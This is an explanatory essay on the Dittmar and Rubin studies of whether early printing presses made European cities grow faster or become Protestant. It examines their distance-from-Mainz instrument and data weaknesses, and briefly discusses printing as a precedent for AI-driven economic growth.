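# Printing, Protestantism and economic growth: the studies of Jeremiah Dittmar and Jared Rubin

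## How can economists measure what the printing press did?

European printing with movable metal type began in Mainz, Germany, around 1450, and within fifty years printers were working in about 205 European cities. Historians have long ranked the press among the inventions that changed Europe most, and two economists have tried to measure its effects. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Jeremiah Dittmar estimated how much faster cities with early presses grew. In 2014, Jared Rubin estimated how much more likely such cities were to become Protestant in the Reformation, the sixteenth-century revolt against the Catholic Church. His book *Rulers, Religion, and Riches* (2017) used that result to help explain why north-western Europe overtook the Middle East. The 2011 and 2014 studies both compare print cities, meaning cities that had at least one press by 1500, with other cities.

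### Printing as a precedent for AI

People now cite the printing press when they argue about artificial intelligence, but such comparisons predate today's chatbots. The World Economic Forum's *This is what Martin Luther tells us about today's technological disruption* (2017) drew lessons for modern technology from Rubin's result, but restated a finding about cities as one about the individuals who lived near a press. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, treat printing as the second great leap in human thinking, after writing, and AI as a further one, because AI analyses and produces knowledge, whereas the press only copied it. In their equation for mental work, printing raises the stock of accessible knowledge by some fraction, but they give no value for that fraction.

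In spring 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues made the narrower claim, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, that generative AI may speed up research much as the press and the word processor did, provided it saves more effort in drafting than it adds in checking. *Why AI Is Not the New Printing Press*, an essay in the newsletter Wisdom in the Machine Age, rejects the comparison as a false equivalence, arguing that a likeness between two technologies is no reason to look less critically at the newer one in the classroom.

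Growth economists disagree widely about what AI will do. American growth has been steady at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will raise it. Jones sees the obstacle as "weak links", the tasks in a chain of production that still need a person and so hold back the rest. Jones notes that we have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody must still decide what to compute. In slides prepared for a talk at Stanford (2026), Jones argues that because software makes up 2% of American output, an infinite supply of it would make the country just 2% richer.

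Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build this into a full model, and readers have quoted very different figures from it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites output that is 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites the fastest scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger considers even that too slow and expects at least 30%.

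With forecasts so far apart, it helps to start from a base rate, a record of how often or how strongly something happened in comparable past cases, and then adjust it. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson (2026) writes that past booms in the few technologies used throughout the economy, such as engines, electricity and computers, added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to yearly productivity growth for a decade or two. Comparing AI to the printing press doesn't give a forecaster a size or duration to work with. If the press did almost nothing for growth, the comparison supports the most cautious of the forecasts above; if the press transformed every city that had one, the comparison supports a bolder forecast. Syverson leaves printing out of his list of precedents, and so does Kishtainy (2025) in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, which relies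 on steam, electricity and computing.

### An invention without a trace

One reason for leaving it out may be that printing barely shows in the economic record. Its spread, however, is well documented. Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press in Mainz between 1446 and 1450. Dittmar combined a British Library catalogue of nearly 28,000 early editions with two histories of the book, and found that 205 of some 1,800 historic cities had presses by 1500. Of these, 56 were in Italy, 40 in Germany, 39 in France and only three in England. Over the same half-century, the real price of books fell by about two-thirds. After 1500, the technique hardly changed for three hundred years and prices fell more slowly.

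Martin Luther called for church reform in 1517, from Wittenberg in eastern Germany, two generations after the press was invented. Cheap pamphlets in German made him the first best-selling author. Because the Reformation began after 1500, it cannot have determined which cities had a press by that year.

Yet economists who looked for the effect of all this on national productivity or income found none. Gregory Clark, in 2001, judged the effect "unmeasurably small". Books were a tiny part of the economy, and buyers responded only modestly to lower prices, so even a steep fall in price could add little to the economy as a whole. Jones reasons the same way about software. Dittmar objects that this reasoning counts only what people saved on books and leaves out the skills they learned from them, the business methods they copied and the trades that gathered around a printer's shop. Economists call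 such benefits to third parties spillovers. The "Solow paradox" is a modern parallel. As Kishtainy recounts, the economist Robert Solow once remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and this remained true until the mid-1990s.

Dittmar addressed the puzzle by comparing cities instead of countries. This makes sense only if the benefits of a press stayed largely in the town that had it, and there is fair evidence that they did. Books were heavy, and damp ruined them. Contracts from the late 1500s show that carrying books about 360 kilometres added 20% to their price, and one merchant family paid the equivalent of 30 days of a craftsman's wages to move 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain. Printers in Strasbourg who wanted to sell a Wittenberg text usually reprinted it. A gap between towns with and without presses could therefore exist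 even where the national total shows no effect.

Nobody has figures for income per head in fifteenth-century cities. Wage records survive for about twenty of them, but only eight cities have records going back to the early 1400s. All eight acquired presses, so there is no city without one to compare them with. Economists therefore use population, which historians have estimated at intervals of a century for hundreds of European cities. There are reasons to think it tracks prosperity. More people died in early modern towns than were born there, so a town could grow only by attracting migrants, who came for wages and opportunities. Also, in an economy where extra output soon supports a larger population, better technology tends to increase the number of people before it makes them richer.

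City growth is an imperfect substitute for economic growth, since national capitals grew for political reasons. Also, a migrant who moves to a city with a press may have left, or passed over, another city, in which case the first city's gain is partly the other's loss. To estimate how much presses contributed to the growth of European cities as a whole, Dittmar has to assume that they did not slow the growth of cities without them.

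### Printers chose their towns

Even if print cities grew faster after 1500, the press may not have been the cause, because printers were businessmen who chose their locations. A full set of equipment cost what a craftsman earned in four to ten years, paper was expensive, and printers recovered their money only as copies sold. They therefore looked for a rich backer and a town with steady demand, such as one with a university or a law court. Among the cities with known populations, 30% had presses by 1500, but those cities held 58% of the urban population.

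A town full of literate merchants would have attracted a printer and might have flourished even without one. Literacy before printing is then an omitted variable, an unmeasured trait that affects both whether a town gets a press and how well it does, and a plain comparison of towns with and without presses attributes its effect to the press. Such a comparison could also understate the benefit of printing, because printers preferred big cities, which tended to grow slowly in this period. Statistical controls can adjust for recorded traits, such as size, harbours and universities, but not for traits that left no record.

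Economists would like to find something that affected which towns got presses for reasons unconnected with the towns' own prospects. This is called an instrumental variable, or instrument. Dittmar and Rubin both use distance from Mainz as their instrument.

### How distance from Mainz works

The argument begins with the difficulty of making metal type. Printers needed thousands of small pieces, hard enough to survive the press and uniform enough to line up. Casting them took a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and the recipe was a trade secret. When one of Gutenberg's early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the man's house to take the press apart before the heirs could get it. The first known printed manual on making type did not appear until 1540.

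For decades, printing spread only through people who had learned the craft. The printers who opened shops across Europe before 1500 were almost all Germans, and most had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his partners or had learned from those apprentices. They set out from Mainz. Travel was expensive, and a printer who found a profitable town had little reason to move on, so printing spread in what the historian Frédéric Barbier called "concentric circles". Guilds and governments did little to stop printers, yet 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. Of two similar towns, the one closer to Mainz was more likely to have a press.

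If secrecy explains the pattern, the pattern should have gone once the secret was out, and it did. Among German-speaking cities still without a press in 1517, Dittmar finds that those close to Mainz were no likelier than others to get one by 1600. (Some of this is automatic, since many of the nearby towns that wanted a press already had it.)

The calculation runs two regressions and divides the second result by the first. The first regression, called the first stage, measures how strongly distance predicts having a press. The second, called the reduced form, measures how strongly distance predicts growth, without including presses. Dittmar uses the natural logarithm of distance, so an increase of one unit means being about 2.7 times as far away. He measures growth in log points, which are close to percentages when small (0.03 is about 3%) but correspond to noticeably higher percentages when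 large (0.58 is about 78%). The first-stage coefficient is −0.06, and the reduced-form coefficient for 1500 to 1600 is −0.03.

Picture two groups of a hundred cities, alike in everything that Dittmar measured, except that the second group lies 2.7 times as far from Mainz. The first stage implies that the far group has six fewer presses. The reduced form implies that its cities grew by 0.03 log points less on average, or 3 log points summed over the hundred. If the missing presses are the only reason, six cities must account for the whole shortfall, at half a log point each:

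effect of a press = reduced form ÷ first stage = −0.03 ÷ −0.06 = 0.5

Dittmar reports 0.58. The difference is rounding: figures that round to 0.03 and 0.06 can give anything from about 0.38 to 0.64.

### Where the instrument could fail

The division is valid only if distance affected who got a press and affected the outcome in no other way. Dittmar's instrument passes the test of the first condition, with a statistic of about 21, where the usual rule-of-thumb minimum is 10. Economists can look for evidence against the second condition, but no test can prove that it holds.

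Distance from Mainz may also reflect other geographic differences between cities. Mainz lies on the Rhine, roughly midway between the Low Countries and northern Italy, in what was then the most urban part of the continent, so towns far from it were often far from many other cities too. For Rubin's question, the rival explanations are partly political, because many towns near Mainz belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, where local rulers and councils had much of the say over religion. Dittmar's regressions control for seaports, navigable rivers, Roman sites, capitals, the quality of regional institutions, and latitude and longitude. Any effect these controls miss is multiplied by about 17, because the calculation divides by 0.06. If being 2.7 times as far from Mainz reduced a city's growth by just 0.01 log points for some reason unconnected with printing, the estimate would be too high by 0.17,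 more than a quarter of its size.

Dittmar checked whether closeness to Mainz helped towns for reasons other than printing. If it did, it should also have helped them between 1400 and 1500, before the press could have mattered. He found no statistically significant relation between distance and growth in that period, but the estimate is too imprecise to be very reassuring. At −0.05, it is larger in size than the −0.03 for the later century, but its standard error is 0.04, against 0.01 for the later one. (In an earlier version of the paper, which compared cities within countries, the sign was the opposite.) The records are too rough to show whether closeness to Mainz had no effect before printing or as much effect as it had afterwards.

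A second check replaces distance from Mainz with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg. None of these distances yields a significant effect of printing. But the estimates range from −14.25 for Paris to 2.21 for Wittenberg, and estimates this erratic usually mean that the first stage is close to zero, in other words that distance from Paris barely predicts which cities had a press. The check confirms that printing spread from Mainz, but it does not test whether being near Mainz benefited cities in other ways.

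The other general threat is that nearby cities may not provide independent evidence. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, explains this with a map. If average income is shown as height, the map has rolling hills, because rich places tend to border rich places. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, has hills too. When one map is laid over the other, peaks will often line up with peaks, or with hollows, by accident. Ordinary statistical tests treat each town as a separate piece of evidence, so an accidental match can look like a real relationship. In a later paper with the same title, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave them two characteristics, generated independently of each other but each varying smoothly across space. An uncorrected test should find a "significant" link about 5% of the time, but it found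 one 38% of the time.

They then re-examined 30 well-known studies that connect modern outcomes with the distant past. After they allowed for broad geographical trends and the similarity of neighbouring places, two of the 30 still had a result significant at the 5% level. Neither Dittmar's study nor Rubin's was among the 30, and Kelly names neither in the 2019 paper nor in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (2021). The most closely related study they tested was Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann's work on Protestantism and literacy in Prussia, where the estimated link shrank by about a sixth and was no longer distinguishable from chance. Conley and Kelly insist that this does not disprove a study, because an effect may exist that the available data cannot reliably detect.

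Still, there are reasons to think that the criticism would apply here. Dittmar's instrument, distance from Mainz, varies very smoothly across the map. He allows for correlation among cities in the same country but treats cities on either side of a border as unrelated. His regressions include latitude, longitude and their product, whereas Conley and Kelly's simplest correction for regional studies adds the squares of both. Those terms might absorb much of what the instrument measures, because on a flat map the square of the distance from any point is exactly a combination of latitude, longitude and their squares. Dittmar's estimate of 0.58 is 2.03 times its standard error, and the conventional threshold is 1.96, so a correction that raised the standard error by 5% would be enough to make the estimate statistically insignificant.

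## Did cities with early presses grow faster?

Most of Dittmar's evidence comes from comparing cities that had early presses with other cities of similar size and position. He then used distance from Mainz as an instrument to check whether printers had picked towns that were already about to grow.

Dittmar's population figures come mainly from a handbook that the economic historian Paul Bairoch and two colleagues published in 1988. It covers 2,204 European towns that had at least 5,000 inhabitants at some time between 1000 and 1800, and lists their populations, in thousands, once a century until 1700 and every fifty years after that. Only 631 towns have a figure for 1500, and only 202 have one for every century from 1300 to 1800. His three sources for presses largely agree, and each lists between 181 and 196 of the 205 print cities. He relied mainly on whether a town had a press rather than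 how much it printed, because the catalogues list books and omit most of the pamphlets and price lists that made up a large share of a printer's work.

### Print cities and the rest

Between 1500 and 1600, the 135 print cities with population figures grew by an average of 0.27 log points, and 319 other cities grew by 0.07, with large cities given more weight in both averages. Print cities therefore grew about 22% relative to the others, a gap of 0.20 log points. From 1500 to 1800 the gap was only 0.07. The gap for 1500–1600 also differed greatly between countries. It was 0.51 in Spain and 0.16 in France, but only 0.04 in Germany and 0.02 in Italy, and these last two countries together had nearly half the print cities. Dutch print cities grew more slowly than other Dutch cities.

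After controlling for country, size, geography and institutions, Dittmar found that print cities grew by an extra 0.19 log points in 1500–1600, about as much as cities on a navigable river (0.18) and far less than capitals (0.95). Their extra growth since 1500 reached 0.26 log points by 1700 and 0.30 by 1800.

The print cities' lead fades in the simple comparison but grows in the regression, mainly because print cities were larger. They averaged about 23,500 inhabitants in 1500, against 7,200 for other cities, and big cities usually grew slowly. The regression compares a print city with other cities of its own size, so a large print city that grew only as fast as small towns counts as having done well. The long-run result therefore depends heavily on how well the regression adjusts for size.

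Dittmar also looked at 1400–1500. The average press arrived in 1476, so the cities that got one typically had none for most of that century. They grew by an extra 0.07 log points, which is not statistically significant. But the standard error is 0.08, so the true figure could be as high as 0.23, and these cities could already have had as large a growth advantage as they had later.

Among the 202 cities with complete records, the number of books printed per inhabitant had no association with growth, although one might expect cities that printed more to grow more if printing caused the growth. Dittmar infers that pamphlets, price lists and the subjects of books mattered more than the number of titles. But the same pattern would appear if having a press were only a sign of a lively town.

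### Sixteen ports

With the 202 complete records, Dittmar could follow the same cities from century to century. He compared each city's growth with its own usual rate, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between cities. He then ran the calculation separately for seaports and for cities without a seaport.

| Extra growth of print cities, in log points (standard error) | All 202 cities | 45 ports | 157 other cities |
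|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1500 | 0.09 (0.16) | 0.27 (0.38) | −0.04 (0.16) |
| 1500–1600 | 0.34 (0.15) | 1.39 (0.42) | 0.10 (0.15) |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13 (0.16) | 0.73 (0.34) | −0.01 (0.17) |
| 1700–1800 | 0.19 (0.14) | 0.84 (0.42) | 0.00 (0.15) |

For all cities together, only the advantage in 1500–1600 is statistically significant, and it comes mostly from the ports. An extra 1.39 log points of growth means that a port with a press ended the century four times as large as a similar port without one. In other cities, the advantage in that century was only 0.10 log points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it was absent afterwards. Only 16 of the 83 print cities in this sample were ports, but they account for about three-quarters of the overall advantage. Averaging 1.39 and 0.10, weighted by the number of print cities in each group, gives 0.35, almost exactly the overall estimate.

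London does not explain this, since the overall results hold without the English cities. Ports in the sample were also less likely than other cities to have a press by 1500 (36% against 43%), and Bordeaux, Marseille and Dublin had none. Dittmar takes this as evidence that printers were not simply choosing places with good commercial prospects. But printers may have chosen the ports with the busiest merchants, and with so few cities, a handful with unusual histories could produce a large estimate.

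Dittmar argues that printing helped cities grow by teaching people how to do business. Merchants who traded over long distances had to work out interest, exchange rates and shares of profit. The first known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, was a course in this kind of arithmetic for youths who wanted to go into trade. In 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as both a debit and a credit. By 1550 printers had issued hundreds of commercial textbooks and merchants' manuals, some with ready-made tables for interest, tariffs and transport costs. This knowledge was most valuable in places that could ship goods cheaply by water.

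Printed grammars also helped towns run schools for children who were not going to learn Latin. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, wandered Europe penniless and started school at 18. He made ropes in Zurich to pay for his books and ended up a wealthy schoolmaster and printer. Dittmar thinks printing did less for industrial techniques, which spread mainly when skilled workers moved.

Printers produced notices and booklets for local use, and their workshops brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together. Booksellers, translators, students and paper mills followed. Because these hardly travelled, they are a better argument for local benefits than the books themselves, which tended to stay near the press that printed them. The Bavarian State Library in Munich holds a much smaller share of the early editions from distant cities than of those from nearby ones. But even a long journey added only about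 a fifth to a book's price, and a merchant would surely have paid that for a manual that raised his profits.

The support for this account is mostly historical rather than statistical. Dittmar finds that skilled workers' wages rose relative to unskilled workers' wages after presses arrived, but nearly every city with wage records had a press, so there are few cities without one for comparison. His main numerical evidence is the contrast between ports and other cities.

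### A larger but vaguer estimate

Dittmar's instrumental estimate of 0.58 log points for 1500–1600 comes from 410 cities and has a standard error of 0.29. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

0.58 ± 1.96 × 0.29 = about 0.01 to 1.15

So a press may have made a city anywhere from 1% to more than 200% larger than it would otherwise have been. The regression's 0.19 lies well inside this range, so the two methods do not contradict each other, and the instrument gives little reason to prefer 0.58 to 0.19.

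Dittmar suggests two reasons why the instrument might give the higher figure. Towns near Mainz may have developed a richer print culture, which a yes-or-no record of presses misses, so 0.58 would measure more than the effect of having a press. Alternatively, towns near Mainz may have had the most to gain from printing. That is plausible for Italy, where the north was closer to Mainz and had better institutions than the south, but the estimate is still above 0.67 when Italian cities are excluded.

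Most of the placebo tests with other cities were too imprecise to add much evidence. Their t statistics imply standard errors above 3 for Amsterdam, London and Wittenberg and above 100 for Paris. With a standard error of 3, only an effect of about 6 log units, a four-hundredfold difference in size, would be statistically significant.

Distance from Venice is the exception, with an estimated effect of 0.08 and a standard error of only about 0.15. The small standard error suggests that it probably predicts presses quite well, as Venice was Europe's leading printing centre. It is therefore more a second instrument than a placebo, and its confidence interval, from roughly −0.2 to 0.4, includes 0.19 but not 0.58. This hardly supports the larger estimate, but it does not refute it, because distance from Venice may well affect growth in other ways.

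Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance slowed the spread of printing at all, because more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries had presses by 1480. Zhao also simulated a country in which an outcome depends entirely on distance from one randomly placed point. Distance from a different, irrelevant point still appeared to matter in 94% of trials. A strong statistical link between presses and distance from Mainz is therefore weak evidence that printing spread outward from there.

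There are answers to this. Zhao's simulated regressions include only distance, whereas Dittmar's also include latitude and longitude. If distance from almost anywhere could predict presses, distance from London or Paris should have done so, but the huge standard errors suggest that it did not. Zhao re-ran regressions on Protestantism and distance from Wittenberg, not those on city growth, and in 2023 knew of no earlier paper that had re-examined research based on distance from Mainz.

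### Clocks and headcounts

Public mechanical clocks are another possible omitted variable. In *Time for Growth*, Boerner and Severgnini (2019) used Bairoch's population figures and an instrument based on solar eclipses, and found that cities with a clock by 1450 grew by about 30 percentage points more than others between 1500 and 1700. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, in *A time to print, a time to reform*, report that towns with clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Dittmar does not control for clocks, so his estimate could include some of their effect.

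When Boerner and Severgnini tested clocks and presses together, both still had a strong effect on growth, which is some reassurance. But towns put up clocks partly for prestige, and needed skilled craftsmen to build them. A clock and a press may both be signs of an ambitious town with skilled people, and neither study can fully separate the effect of the machines from the effects of that ambition and skill.

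The weaknesses of Bairoch's figures also affect both studies. Pfister (2020), in *Urban population in Germany, 1500–1850*, searched a wider range of sources for 412 German towns. For the years 1525 to 1549, he found 41 population figures for 77 towns. Few came from a census, and historians had usually counted taxpayers, hearths or houses and multiplied the count, often by five. Pfister calls the quality of his own data "very limited", even though they are fuller than Bairoch's.

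For a small town that the handbook lists at 5,000 inhabitants, rounding alone can cause an error of up to 10%, because the true figure may be anywhere from 4,500 to 5,500. Some estimates are based on a town's area, and a lecture slide titled *Paul Bairoch* gives their margins of error as about 20% for 1300–1500 and 10% for 1550–1800. A 20% error in one city is as large as the effect that the regression attributes to a press.

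Historians agree more about the populations of larger cities. The *Data Appendix* to a study of European and Middle Eastern cities cuts Bairoch's figure for Córdoba around 1000 from 450,000 to 110,000, but its figures for western Europe in 1500 correlate at 0.986 with a separate compilation by Jan de Vries. Even so, two lists can match closely on which cities were big and still differ on how fast each one grew.

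Random errors in the figures for 1600 would only make the estimate less precise, but errors in the figures for 1500 make the effect of a press look larger than it was, because Dittmar uses those figures both to calculate growth and to adjust for size. Suppose the handbook lists two towns at 10,000 in 1500, and only one has a press. Print cities were generally larger, so the handbook is more likely to have understated the population of the town with the press. If the figures for 1600 are accurate, that town will seem to have grown more even if neither grew. Such errors may also explain part of the 0.07 for 1400–1500. Economists could repeat the comparison with *European urban population, 700 - 2000*, a newer dataset of 2,262 settlements with revised estimates, although it also uses imputation to fill gaps.

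### How large was the effect?

Dittmar writes in his article's abstract that print cities grew "60% faster" than similar cities, but in the conclusion he gives a range of 20 to 78 percentage points. The low end is the regression estimate of 0.19 log points, or 21%, and the high end is the instrumental-variable estimate of 0.58 log points, or 78%. The 60% seems to be an instrumental-variable estimate too, because in an earlier summary for the website VoxEU, Dittmar reported 60 percentage points from that method, 21 from the regression, and at least 35 from following the same cities over time.

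Dittmar estimated differences in city size at the end of the century. If two similar cities were the same size in 1500, the one with a press was 21% larger by 1600 on his lower estimate and 78% larger on his higher one. The phrase "60% faster" could easily suggest a growth rate 1.6 times as high, which he did not estimate.

Dittmar also calculates how much of all city growth printing accounts for. The regression covers 495 cities, of which 135 had presses, and the average city grew by 0.27 log points:

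extra growth per city, averaged over all cities = 0.19 × 135 ÷ 495 = 0.052

share of average growth = 0.052 ÷ 0.27 = 19%

He reports 18%, and rounding can explain the difference. With the instrument's estimate, he gets 68%. The same calculation gives 59%, but that estimate comes from the smaller sample of 410 cities. Both shares depend on his assumption that presses did not slow growth elsewhere. The true share would be zero if every extra inhabitant of a print city had come from a town without a press.

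The effects look modest when spread over a hundred years. A print city grew 0.19 to 0.58 percentage points a year faster than a similar city without a press. Averaged over all cities, with and without presses, printing added about 0.05 to 0.18 percentage points to annual growth. This average gives a small town the same weight as Paris. Print cities held 58% of the urban population, so if large cities gained proportionally as much as small ones, the effect on total urban population would be about twice as large.

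All of these percentages are rates of population growth. A city's population can grow by half without its inhabitants becoming richer, so the percentages do not measure growth in income or productivity.

### What war took back

Printing may also have done economic damage by helping to spread a religious conflict. Between 1500 and 1800, cities with early presses grew less than other cities in both Germany (by 0.18 log points) and the Netherlands (by 0.40). Dittmar links this to the wars between Catholics and Protestants, especially the Thirty Years War (1618–1648), which emptied many flourishing German cities and cut the output of German presses by roughly 80%. Leiden, later the home of the Elsevier publishing house, lost a third of its people in a Spanish siege in the 1570s. He argues that economists cannot treat these wars as bad luck unrelated to the press, because Protestants depended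 on print to spread their message.

The losses from the Thirty Years' War were large enough to matter. Pfister estimates that Germany's urban population fell by about a third between 1618 and 1650 and did not return to its sixteenth-century trend until 1811. But he also finds that small towns suffered more, and for longer, than large ones. Print cities were mostly large, so on that count the war should have hurt them less than their neighbours.

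The timing does not fit Dittmar's explanation perfectly either. German print cities had a growth advantage of only 0.04 log points in 1500–1600, before the Thirty Years War began. When he leaves German cities out of the century-by-century comparison, the advantage of print cities in 1600–1700 rises from 0.13 to 0.22, as his explanation would predict, but neither figure is statistically significant. He does not estimate how much the wars reduced growth in print cities, and how much of that reduction was due to printing depends on whether the Reformation would have spread as far without it.

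## Did early presses make cities Protestant?

Historians argued over whether the Reformation needed the printing press long before economists had data on the question. In their admiring 1958 history of printing, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin refused to revive the "ridiculous thesis" that the Reformation was the child of the press. The historian Moeller took the opposite view, "No printing, no Reformation," and Elizabeth Eisenstein, in 1979, and Mark Edwards, in 1994, also defended a link between the two.

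Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012), the working paper behind the 2014 article, used city records to examine whether cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant.

### Pamphlets read aloud

The argument that presses helped make cities Protestant relies mainly on pamphlets. These were cheap, easy to hide and usually about eight pages long. Most people could not read, but pamphlets were written to be read aloud in public, and pedlars called out the titles of illustrated sheets that insulted the pope. Between 1517 and 1520, Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies. There was no copyright, so printers elsewhere reprinted texts that sold well instead of importing them. Luther at first circulated his theses privately, but printed editions soon appeared in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel. People in or near a town with a press could therefore get such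 works more cheaply.

Eisenstein thought printing might also have made townspeople want reform. It raised the standing of the middle class, who had reasons to resent the Church and the landowners.

A simple count only slightly supports the idea that early presses made cities Protestant. Among German-speaking cities, 43% of those that printed religious pamphlets between 1517 and 1530 were Protestant by 1530, against 30% of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. By 1600 the difference had vanished. Augsburg printed by far the most pamphlets in the early years and was still Catholic in 1530. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a town turning Protestant would have wanted more Protestant pamphlets.

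In most towns, a few educated priests and scholars took up the ideas of Luther, or of Huldrych Zwingli in Zürich, and preached them from the pulpit. City councils often made the new faith official. Pamphlets seldom converted a town by themselves, so if the press mattered, it was partly because it supplied these people with arguments.

### The answer depends on the method

Rubin collected data on 756 cities in central and western Europe, 178 of which had a press by 1500, and recorded whether each was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the raw data, cities with an early press were slightly less likely to be Protestant. By 1600, 29.8% of them were Protestant, compared with 35.1% of other cities, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

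City size distorts this comparison. Large cities were more likely to have a press and less likely to become Protestant. Among cities with at least 10,000 inhabitants, 25% of print cities were Protestant by 1600 and only 16% of the others. Among smaller cities the two shares were almost equal, at 37% and 39%. (Rubin's regression without controls shows a much larger gap against print cities, 20.5 percentage points in 1600, but this is an artefact. The regression has no constant term, which forces the predicted Protestant share among cities without a press to 50%.)

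Rubin then controlled for population, universities, bishops, access to water, membership of the Hanseatic trading league and the type of ruler. He also controlled for region and for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and Zwingli worked. He used distance from Mainz as an instrument for having a press, as Dittmar had done when studying growth.

| Extra chance that a print city was Protestant, in percentage points (standard error) | 1530 | 1560 | 1600 |
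|---|---|---|---|
| With controls | 0.1 (9.1) | 9.4 (4.7) | 11.0 (3.0) |
| With controls and the instrument | 52.1 (9.6) | 43.6 (12.6) | 28.7 (14.0) |
| Number of cities | 200 | 361 | 316 |
| First-stage F statistic | 11.0 | 13.5 | 14.5 |

The two methods' estimates differ most for 1530. With controls alone, the estimated effect is almost exactly zero, but the standard error is large and the true figure could lie anywhere from −18 to 18 points. With the instrument, the range is 33 to 71 points. The effect also grows over the century in the first row but shrinks in the second.

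The published abstract of Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014) gives a result only for 1600, when print cities were "at minimum 29 percentage points more likely" to be Protestant. This matches the working paper's estimate of 28.7 points, but the 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 1 to 56, so "at minimum" does not mean that smaller effects are ruled out. A still earlier version, Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2011), led with 57.4 points, but for a different comparison, which looked at cities in the Holy Roman Empire within ten miles of a press.

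### Why the instrument raises the estimate

Rubin attributes the jump to the Church being one of the printers' best early customers. It ordered prayer books, ordinances and indulgences (certificates that promised relief from punishment for sins), and monasteries invited printers in. Towns where the Church was strong therefore attracted presses but also resisted the Reformation, so simply comparing cities with and without presses understates the press's effect. This fits his 1600 sample, in which having a bishop made a city about 20 percentage points more likely to have a press and 9 points less likely to be Protestant.

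But the plain regression already controls for bishops and universities. The Church would need to have had a great deal of influence beyond what those two variables capture to explain why the 1530 estimate rises from zero to 52. It may have had that influence, but a fault in the instrument would also produce a jump.

Alternatively, the instrument may mainly measure the effect in small towns. Rubin notes that closeness to Mainz mattered most for these, whereas large cities tended to get a press wherever they were. A press may have had a larger effect in a small town, in which case 52 points would be a fair estimate for such places but too high for Nuremberg or Cologne.

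Rubin suggests that the decline after 1530 happened because more towns acquired presses, politics came to matter more and the Catholic Church fought back. This is plausible, but the three intervals overlap so much that the decline is uncertain. For 1600, the instrument's estimate of 28.7 is not statistically distinguishable from the plain regression's 11.0.

That 1600 figure, which is the one given in the published abstract, is also the least robust of the three. Rubin's main method treats having a press as a continuous quantity, although a city either had one or did not. In the working paper, he also used bivariate probit, a method designed for two yes-or-no variables, and the estimate for 1600 became negative and statistically insignificant. The other results were weaker but broadly similar.

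Rubin's first stage makes his estimate less sensitive to small faults than Dittmar's. Being 2.7 times as far from Mainz lowers the chance of a press by 18 or 19 percentage points in Rubin's sample, compared with 6 in Dittmar's, so the effect of any unmeasured advantage of being near Mainz is multiplied by about 5 instead of 17. Such an advantage could still matter. If it made nearby towns 3 points more likely to turn Protestant, it would add roughly 16 points to Rubin's estimate.

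Rubin's F statistics of 11 to 14 pass the usual threshold of 10, but economists now often apply a stricter one. Jeremy Edwards's appendix to *Did Protestantism Promote Prosperity via Higher Human Capital?*, a re-examination of research on nineteenth-century Prussia, uses a threshold of about 23. Below that, an instrument may be too weak for the usual margins of error to be reliable. A weak instrument tends to pull an estimate towards the plain regression result, so this probably doesn't explain why Rubin's figures are so high.

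Edwards's history of the Rhineland, downriver from Mainz, supports the worry that towns near Mainz already differed politically from those farther away. The region had weak landlords and fragmented politics from the Middle Ages onwards, well before printing. On the other hand, Mainz and Cologne were seats of powerful archbishops and stayed Catholic, which would bias the estimate downwards. Rubin also found that distance from Mainz was unrelated to whether a city had a bishop, belonged to the Hanseatic League or was a Free Imperial City (one that answered to the emperor and to no local prince).

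### Only where religion was in dispute

The sample falls from 756 cities to between 200 and 361 because the method cannot use regions where every city made the same choice. Rubin therefore had to drop Italy, Spain, Portugal, England, Scandinavia and the Netherlands. For 1530 he also dropped France, Scotland and Ireland. Most of the remaining cities belonged to the Holy Roman Empire.

The estimates therefore apply to places that could still have either become Protestant or stayed Catholic. Italy had more cities with presses than any other country, but none of them became Protestant. Reformers could use a press in Strasbourg in ways they could not use one in Venice or Seville. Pettegree and Hall (2004), in *The Reformation and the Book*, compared publishing across Europe and found that France differed from the German pattern in almost every respect. They question whether print and Protestantism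 had any natural affinity.

Within the Empire, the raw pattern fits Rubin's argument better. Of the ten German-speaking cities that printed most in the 1470s, seven were Protestant by 1530, compared with a third of all German-speaking cities. However, distance from Wittenberg mattered far more than having a press. In the plain regression for 1600, being 2.7 times as far from Wittenberg lowered a city's chance of being Protestant by 39 percentage points, while having a press raised it by 11.

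Neighbouring cities may not provide independent evidence here either. Rubin allows for similarities among cities with the same ruler, but he treats each self-governing city as a separate territory. If these cities copied their neighbours, as many surely did, his standard errors are too small.

### The conflict with Dittmar over growth

Dittmar found that cities farther from Mainz grew more slowly in the sixteenth century. Rubin looked for the same relation in 192 of his cities and did not find it. He estimated that cities 2.7 times as far away grew by 0.057 log points more, whereas Dittmar's estimate was −0.03. For the fifteenth century, with 135 cities, Rubin found no significant relation either.

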